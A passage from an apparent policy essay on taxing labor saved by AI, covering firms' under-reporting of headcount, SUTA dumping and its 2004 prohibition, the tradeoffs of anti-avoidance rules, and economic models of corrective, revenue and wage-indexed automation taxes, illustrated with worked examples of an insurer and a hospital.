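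These studies relied mainly on the number of employees that firms declared. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's size from social security records of individual workers for 2002 to 2015, and the spike in firms at 49 employees disappeared. About 50 percent of firms declared fewer employees than the records showed, and this share rose to about 70 percent near the threshold. Many of those errors must be innocent, since firms away from the threshold had nothing to gain by understating their size.

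Firms that understated their size seem to have avoided having to set up a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent where declared size reached 50 employees, but there was no jump where actual size reached 50. Firms risked little by giving a false figure, because the tax office generally didn't use it and so didn't check it.

A savings tax could avoid much of this problem by counting workers from the wage records that employers already file for each person, but a firm could still actually split in two.

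### How employers shed bad layoff records

American states raise an employer's unemployment insurance tax rate as the employer's former workers draw benefits. Some employers have restructured to escape the higher rate, moving workers to a company with a better record. This is called SUTA dumping, after the state unemployment tax acts.

Suppose a builder pays 8 percent on $10 million of taxable wages, or $800,000. It sets up a subsidiary and employs a few office workers there until the subsidiary qualifies for a 2 percent rate. It then moves $9 million of its payroll to the subsidiary, and the combined tax falls to $260,000. Employers have also bought small businesses for their low rates, or leased their workers from a company that became the legal employer.

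In *Unemployment Insurance*, Cramer (2003) told Congress about an investigation by its audit office, the GAO. Fourteen states had found cases of dumping in the previous three years, with losses of more than $120 million. A GAO agent posing as the owner of a construction company called four consulting firms, and three were willing to help. One consultant called the practice "kind of a shell game" but said it was legal. Another suggested moving the employees' computers and telephones too, so that the new company would seem to have some substance. At the time, 21 states had no law specifically against dumping.

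The *SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004* required every state to adopt a law against shifting workers or businesses between companies to lower unemployment insurance taxes. If a business moves between companies under substantially common ownership, management or control, its layoff record moves with it. A new employer that buys a business mainly for its low tax rate doesn't get that rate. States must also penalize people who knowingly break these rules or advise others to.

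*Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K), SSA*, by Coffey, Vroman and colleagues, reports that states had investigated 1,640 cases and found 787 violations by September 2006. The states billed employers $102.3 million, about $130,000 per violation, and had collected $52.5 million. Employers lost 34 of the 38 decided appeals. Some states still worried about employers that moved payroll across state lines. Coffey and colleagues considered it too early to judge the law.

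Later figures don't settle the question either. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Should Do More to Help States Curtail Unemployment Insurance Tax Avoidance* (2017) counts 9,478 dumping transfers and about $78 million in tax due from October 2012 to March 2015. That is roughly $31 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $37 billion in state unemployment tax that GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2006) expected employers to pay in 2006. Dumping may have become rare, or states may have been missing it. Six reported no cases at all, and 23 of the other 47 couldn't properly support their figures. (The count of states includes Washington, D.C., and two territories.)

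Over the same two and a half years, states found 777,935 workers whom employers had wrongly treated as contractors. Under a savings tax, an employer could misclassify employees this way before adopting AI to lower the baseline labor costs used to calculate its savings.

The 2004 law is a useful model for stopping firms from using a shell company to shed a baseline. But it is easier to enforce than a savings tax would be, because the state already has records of the benefits an employer's former workers have drawn, whereas a transferred baseline would still be only an estimate of how many people the firm needs.

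### What countermeasures would cost other firms

Six rule changes could make avoidance harder or disputes simpler, but each could also lead to taxing firms that saved no labor. The table assumes $50,000 jobs throughout.

| Rule | Firm it is meant to tax | Firm it could tax wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year average baseline | Insurer that cut 30 clerks just before adopting AI: $153,000 | Insurer that lost 30 jobs with a big client a year earlier: $76,500 |
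| Industry-wide baseline | New insurer with AI and 70 clerks: $321,300 | Insurer that always needed only 84 clerks: $214,200 |
| Group-level count | Insurer that split in two to stay under a size limit: $229,500 | Family that closes its 20-person restaurant while its bookkeeping firm uses AI: $153,000 |
| Successor liability | New company that takes over the insurer's business with AI and 70 clerks: $229,500 | Buyer that saves 60 of 100 jobs at a failing insurer: $306,000 |
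| Presumption that AI caused job losses | Insurer that calls its 30 layoffs a restructuring: $229,500 | Furniture store that lays off 30 people in a recession: $229,500 |
| Optional safe harbor of 10 percent of staff | Insurer that saved 30 jobs: $76,500 | Firm of 100 that saved none but can't afford a dispute: $76,500 |

Averaging headcount over three years makes December layoffs less useful for avoiding the tax. With year-end counts of 100, 100 and 70, the insurer's baseline is 90, and it owes tax on 20 jobs instead of none. A longer average would recover more of the avoided tax, but it would also tax firms for older, unrelated job losses and understate the savings of a company that had been growing quickly.

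Only the industry-wide baseline, of the six, covers a completely new firm. Unemployment insurance has a similar rule. The Congressional Research Service's *State Unemployment Taxes and SUTA Dumping* says a state may charge a new employer without a layoff record a reduced rate of at least 1 percent but less than the standard 5.4 percent. The table uses the earlier figure of 16 clerks per $1 million of revenue. The taxable savings will gradually disappear if officials update that figure as insurers automate, but the figure will be out of date if they don't.

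Group-level counting would stop firms from avoiding the tax by splitting up, but without successor liability, owners could offset job cuts by buying other companies. After the insurer cut 30 clerks, its owner could buy a cleaning company with 30 employees and bring the group's headcount back to 100. To prevent this, the group's baseline has to include the cleaning company's past headcount. For sales between unrelated parties, Congress could follow the 2004 law and consider the buyer's purpose. This would spare most buyers that rescue failing firms, but it would require another judgment about motives.

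The law could presume that AI displaced any job lost within, say, two years of its adoption, unless the employer proved otherwise. Firms would then gain much less from relabeling job cuts, and the presumption could also cover posts left unfilled. But small firms would often pay tax they didn't owe because challenging it would cost more. If an economist's report costs $40,000 and the disputed tax on four jobs is $30,600, paying the tax is cheaper, even for an employer that would win the dispute.

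The safe harbor would let an employer report savings equal to 10 percent of its earlier staff instead of proving the true amount. This would end arguments over labels and causes, but it would not prevent any of the ways firms could reduce the tax. Employers that saved more than 10 percent would use it, while those that saved less would try to prove a lower figure. The government would therefore lose revenue on the firms that automated most.

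Most of these rules would not cover an unrelated supplier that automates the insurer's work. A presumption would cover the insurer only if it applied to firms that buy automated services as well as those that use AI themselves. An industry-wide baseline would tax the insurer without that extension, because the insurer would have few clerks relative to its revenue. But it would also tax an insurer whose supplier used human clerks to process the same claims.

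## Does the purpose of the tax require knowing the savings?

The purpose of a tax on automation determines how accurately the savings must be measured. A government may want to replace revenue it loses as wages shrink, tax labor and machines equally, or correct a harm that automating firms do to others.

| Aim | What officials need to know | Do they need a figure for each firm's saved labor? |
|---|---|---|
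| Replace lost revenue | The national shortfall, and total sales or profits that a new tax could reach | No |
| Treat labor and machines equally | Tax rates on each, and what firms spend on each | No |
| Correct a harm | The harm per automated job, and how many jobs each firm automated | Yes, at least the number of jobs |

Politicians often combine these aims. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar calls for an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program." The two goals partly conflict, because a tax that stops a firm from automating collects nothing from it.

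### Revenue and equal treatment

Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). A government that wants to protect this revenue needs to know how much money is missing, but not which employers are responsible. Suppose US payroll taxes fall $18 billion short and companies sell $600 billion of AI services. A 3 percent tax on those sales would fill the gap, and Congress could change the rate the following year if the estimate was wrong. The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood favor don't require a figure for each firm's savings either.

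A tax meant to treat workers and AI equally doesn't require a count of the jobs each firm automated. Suppose payroll tax adds its full 15.3 percent, or $7,650, to the cost of a $50,000 clerk. The insurer's AI costs $20,000 for each of the 30 jobs it replaces under the headcount baseline, and carries no such tax. Congress could charge $7,650 for every job the AI replaces, or it could charge 15.3 percent of the price of the AI. Under either rule, AI is cheaper than a clerk only if it costs less than $50,000 per job before tax, the same threshold as if there were no taxes. The percentage rule requires only the invoice, but it would raise $91,800 from the insurer instead of $229,500.

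Taxing the full invoice would overcharge somewhat, since the vendor already pays payroll tax on its own engineers. A value-added levy avoids that problem. The size of the tax code's existing tilt toward automation is in dispute. Boston University's *We are paying for robots to take our jobs seriously* reports an estimate by Acemoglu and his coauthors that removing the tilt could raise US employment by up to 6 percent. The dispute is about national averages, so settling it wouldn't require estimating any one firm's savings.

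### Why competing firms might automate too much

The corrective argument depends on how automation affects people outside the firm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose the insurer is one of seven identical firms, and the clerks spend half their income on the industry's products. A clerk who loses a $50,000 job recovers 30 percent of the pay from other work or benefits. The industry then loses $17,500 in sales, half of the $35,000 the clerk doesn't recover. The insurer loses $2,500 of those sales, and its six rivals together lose the other $15,000.

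Automating the easiest jobs still benefits the seven firms as a group. Replacing one clerk saves $30,000 after the cost of the AI and costs the firms $17,500 in sales between them, so together they gain $12,500. But in the model each further job is harder to automate. If a job would cost an extra $20,000 a year to fit into the new system, automating it saves the insurer only $10,000. The insurer loses $2,500 in sales and still gains $7,500, but the seven firms together lose $7,500. Each firm gains by automating such a job whatever the others do. If all seven automate one, each saves $10,000, loses $17,500 in sales and ends up $7,500 worse off. A promise not to automate these jobs wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

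The corrective tax charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose:

**tax per automated job = wage × share of pay not recovered × share of income spent in the industry × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)**

Here the tax is $15,000. It turns the insurer's $7,500 gain from automating the difficult job into a $7,500 loss, so the insurer keeps the clerk. The easy jobs are still worth automating. A monopoly would owe nothing, since it already bears the whole loss in sales.

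This is a charge per automated task, not a tax on savings. In the model each automated task displaces one worker, so a 30 percent tax on gross savings would have the same effect as the charge when every clerk earns $50,000. A tax on net savings would not, because net savings on the difficult job are $10,000. Even after a 50 percent tax, the insurer would keep $5,000, more than the $2,500 it would lose in sales, so it would still automate. An ordinary tax on profit doesn't change the decision, because it reduces the gain and the lost sales by the same percentage.

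### What the authority would have to know

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that officials could set the rate from industry-level data. The wage and the number of firms are easy enough to find. The share of income spent in the industry is harder, because it depends on how officials define the industry. Clerks spend less than half their pay on insurance, and if the share is 5 percent, the tax is $1,500 a job. If officials count all spending, at 90 percent of income, nearly all the lost sales fall on other firms and the tax is about $31,500 a job.

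To collect the tax, officials would also need to know how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this practical challenge and suggest mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. Those records don't contain a baseline, and a count of the AI's tasks would include work that did not cause anyone to lose a job, such as rereading old claims.

The harm is uncertain. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their gains in the industry. In an extension where they do, the problem disappears once they spend about 58 percent of the saving, using the insurer's figures. The basic model also holds output fixed, so lost spending lowers prices, but its measure of welfare leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. It also has no central bank to support demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale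 at which the effect would be visible, and they describe the effect as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the same formula would give a subsidy.

### A good rate on a bad baseline

In the model, the loss from too much or too little automation grows with the square of the error. A tax at half the correct rate therefore removes three quarters of the loss, while a tax at twice the correct rate leaves the loss as large as it would be with no tax. Officials can miss the correct rate by a wide margin and still reduce the loss, but an error in the baseline can use up that margin.

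Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to buy the AI at all, and would owe nothing if it didn't. The table keeps the correct rate of $15,000 a job and changes only the baseline.

| Clerks it would really have employed | Officials' baseline | Tax | Insurer's gain after tax | Buys the AI? | Effect on the seven firms' combined pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | $225,000 | −$112,500 | No | None |
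| 85 | 75 | $75,000 | $37,500 | Yes | −$112,500 |
| 100 | 100 | $450,000 | $375,000 | Yes | $375,000 |
| 100 | 139 | $1,035,000 | −$210,000 | No | None |

In the second row, the insurer has persuaded officials that it planned to outsource 25 jobs, when it really planned to outsource 15. This makes a harmful purchase profitable despite the tax, and the seven firms end up exactly where they would have been without the tax. In the last row, officials have used the top of the 95 percent range from the earlier statistical example, and the tax blocks a purchase worth $375,000 to the industry.

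A wrong baseline matters less after the purchase, provided it stays fixed. The insurer pays $15,000 in tax for each additional clerk it replaces, whether the baseline is 75 or 139. But with a fixed baseline, it also pays $15,000 for each clerk it lets go because it lost a client.

### Why other models recommend low or temporary taxes

In most models, the purpose of a robot tax is instead to narrow pay gaps. An income tax depends on what people earn, not on whether robots compete with them. A robot tax can raise the wages of workers who do compete with robots, though this reduces output somewhat.

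Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that governments should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate a tax rate from the measured effect of robots on wages at different levels of pay, without needing to know how firms divide tasks between robots and people. An April 2022 draft gave a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. By December the range was 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?* Werning calls people who want a steep tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The rate is low partly because income tax already does some of the redistribution. It may fall further as robots spread, since each additional robot then affects wages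 less.

In Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), the best policy is to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. But changing the income tax achieves most of the benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the best long-run robot tax is zero because taxing robots discourages investment. They judge policies by an average across the population, so a policy can score well even if displaced workers lose. When machines substitute closely for unskilled workers, Nakatani and Miyamoto favor a higher consumption tax to fund payments to displaced workers.

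Costinot and Werning's estimates come from industrial robots, so they may not carry over to AI. The direction of change isn't settled either. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), protecting the wages of workers whom AI can replace may require an ever higher tax on the workers it helps. Still, a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent on the insurer's $600,000 AI bill is only $6,000 to $22,200, compared with $450,000 for the corrective tax on 30 jobs.

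### Taxing machines without telling them apart

*On the implementability of a "robot tax"* (Koizumi 2023, *Economics Bulletin*) models a government that can't distinguish machines that replace workers, such as self-checkouts, from machines that help them, such as ordinary cash registers. In this model, the best single tax rate on both kinds of machine is above zero.

Part of the reason is that a self-checkout has to cost more than a register in an economy that uses both, because it also does the cashier's work. If a cashier costs $30,000 a year, a register $2,000 and a self-checkout $32,000, a 5 percent tax on both machines adds $1,600 to the cost of the self-checkout and $100 to the cost of the register. The cashier's wage can then rise by $1,500 before the shop prefers the self-checkout.

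The result depends on a simplified production function, and the note doesn't estimate how large the tax should be. The result also applies less well to AI than to checkouts, because the hospital's AI, which helps nurses, costs as much as the insurer's.

### Letting the rate follow wages

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, object to any fixed rate because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly complement them. Using an extension of a standard model of automation, they find that a tax designed for the first case causes large losses in the second, and a subsidy has the opposite problem.

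They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when real wages rise. Of the policies they compare, only this rule improves welfare in both cases. Congress would first equalize the taxes on labor and capital, then create a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would tie the rate, which could be negative, to unemployment caused by AI or to changes in real wages.

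Suppose the rate were 3 percent for every 1 percent fall in real wages. After a 2 percent fall, the insurer would owe $36,000 on its $600,000 of AI. After a 1 percent rise, it would receive $18,000. The rate in H.R. 10044 also follows the labor market, but it never drops below its starting level.

This design doesn't require knowing any firm's savings, but the choice of index matters. Using unemployment "caused by AI" still requires determining the cause, though that is easier with national averages than for a single firm. Real wages avoid that question but can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 clerks paid $50,000 each and 20 engineers paid $150,000 each. If it automates the jobs of 30 clerks and lays them off, its average wage rises by 8 percent although nobody got a raise, and a rule based on average pay would reward it for the layoffs. To avoid this, the independent body would have to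 follow the same workers over time or adjust for the mix of jobs.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests a broader set of triggers, including rapid AI investment and a falling labor share. These would activate a surcharge on large firms' unusually high AI profits, with rebates for workers in exposed jobs and places. Officials would still need a way to measure those profits.

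### When a crude tax is good enough

A more accurate tax base is worth having only if the errors it removes do more harm than the cost of measuring it. A perfectly accurate payroll tax on saved labor would take $229,500 from the insurer, which saved the labor of 30 jobs, and nothing from the hospital, which saved none. If both firms contest their bills and each side of each dispute pays an economist $40,000, the disputes cost $160,000, or 70 percent of the revenue. A tax of about 19 percent on AI spending would raise the same total, $114,750 from each firm, and could be calculated from their invoices.

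If the aim is revenue, the crude tax is probably better, even though it is unfair to the hospital. If the aim is to correct a harm, the tax undercharges the insurer and penalizes the hospital, which did no harm. The hospital might also give up AI that helps its nurses. If the system is worth $700,000 a year to the hospital, $100,000 more than it costs, the tax would wipe out that gain and the hospital would cancel the system.

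Brookings' *Tax not the robots* makes this objection about robots, citing studies in which firms that adopted them later employed more people. It proposes reducing the difference between taxes on labor and capital instead. The French and Spanish studies weaken the evidence, because adopters there grew while their competitors shrank. But the objection doesn't depend on that evidence, since some AI clearly does help workers.

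How much that matters depends mostly on the rate. A buyer gives up AI only if the tax exceeds the AI's value to the buyer minus its price. At 3 percent, the hospital would keep its system. There is also some evidence that a crude measure can help workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that South Korea's change to its automation tax credit may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

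At the low rates most of the models support, measuring the savings accurately isn't worth the money, because a $40,000 economist's report would cost more than the insurer's entire tax, which is at most $22,200. A charge of $15,000 a job is large enough to justify careful measurement, but it would also lead the insurer to dispute every clerk in the baseline.
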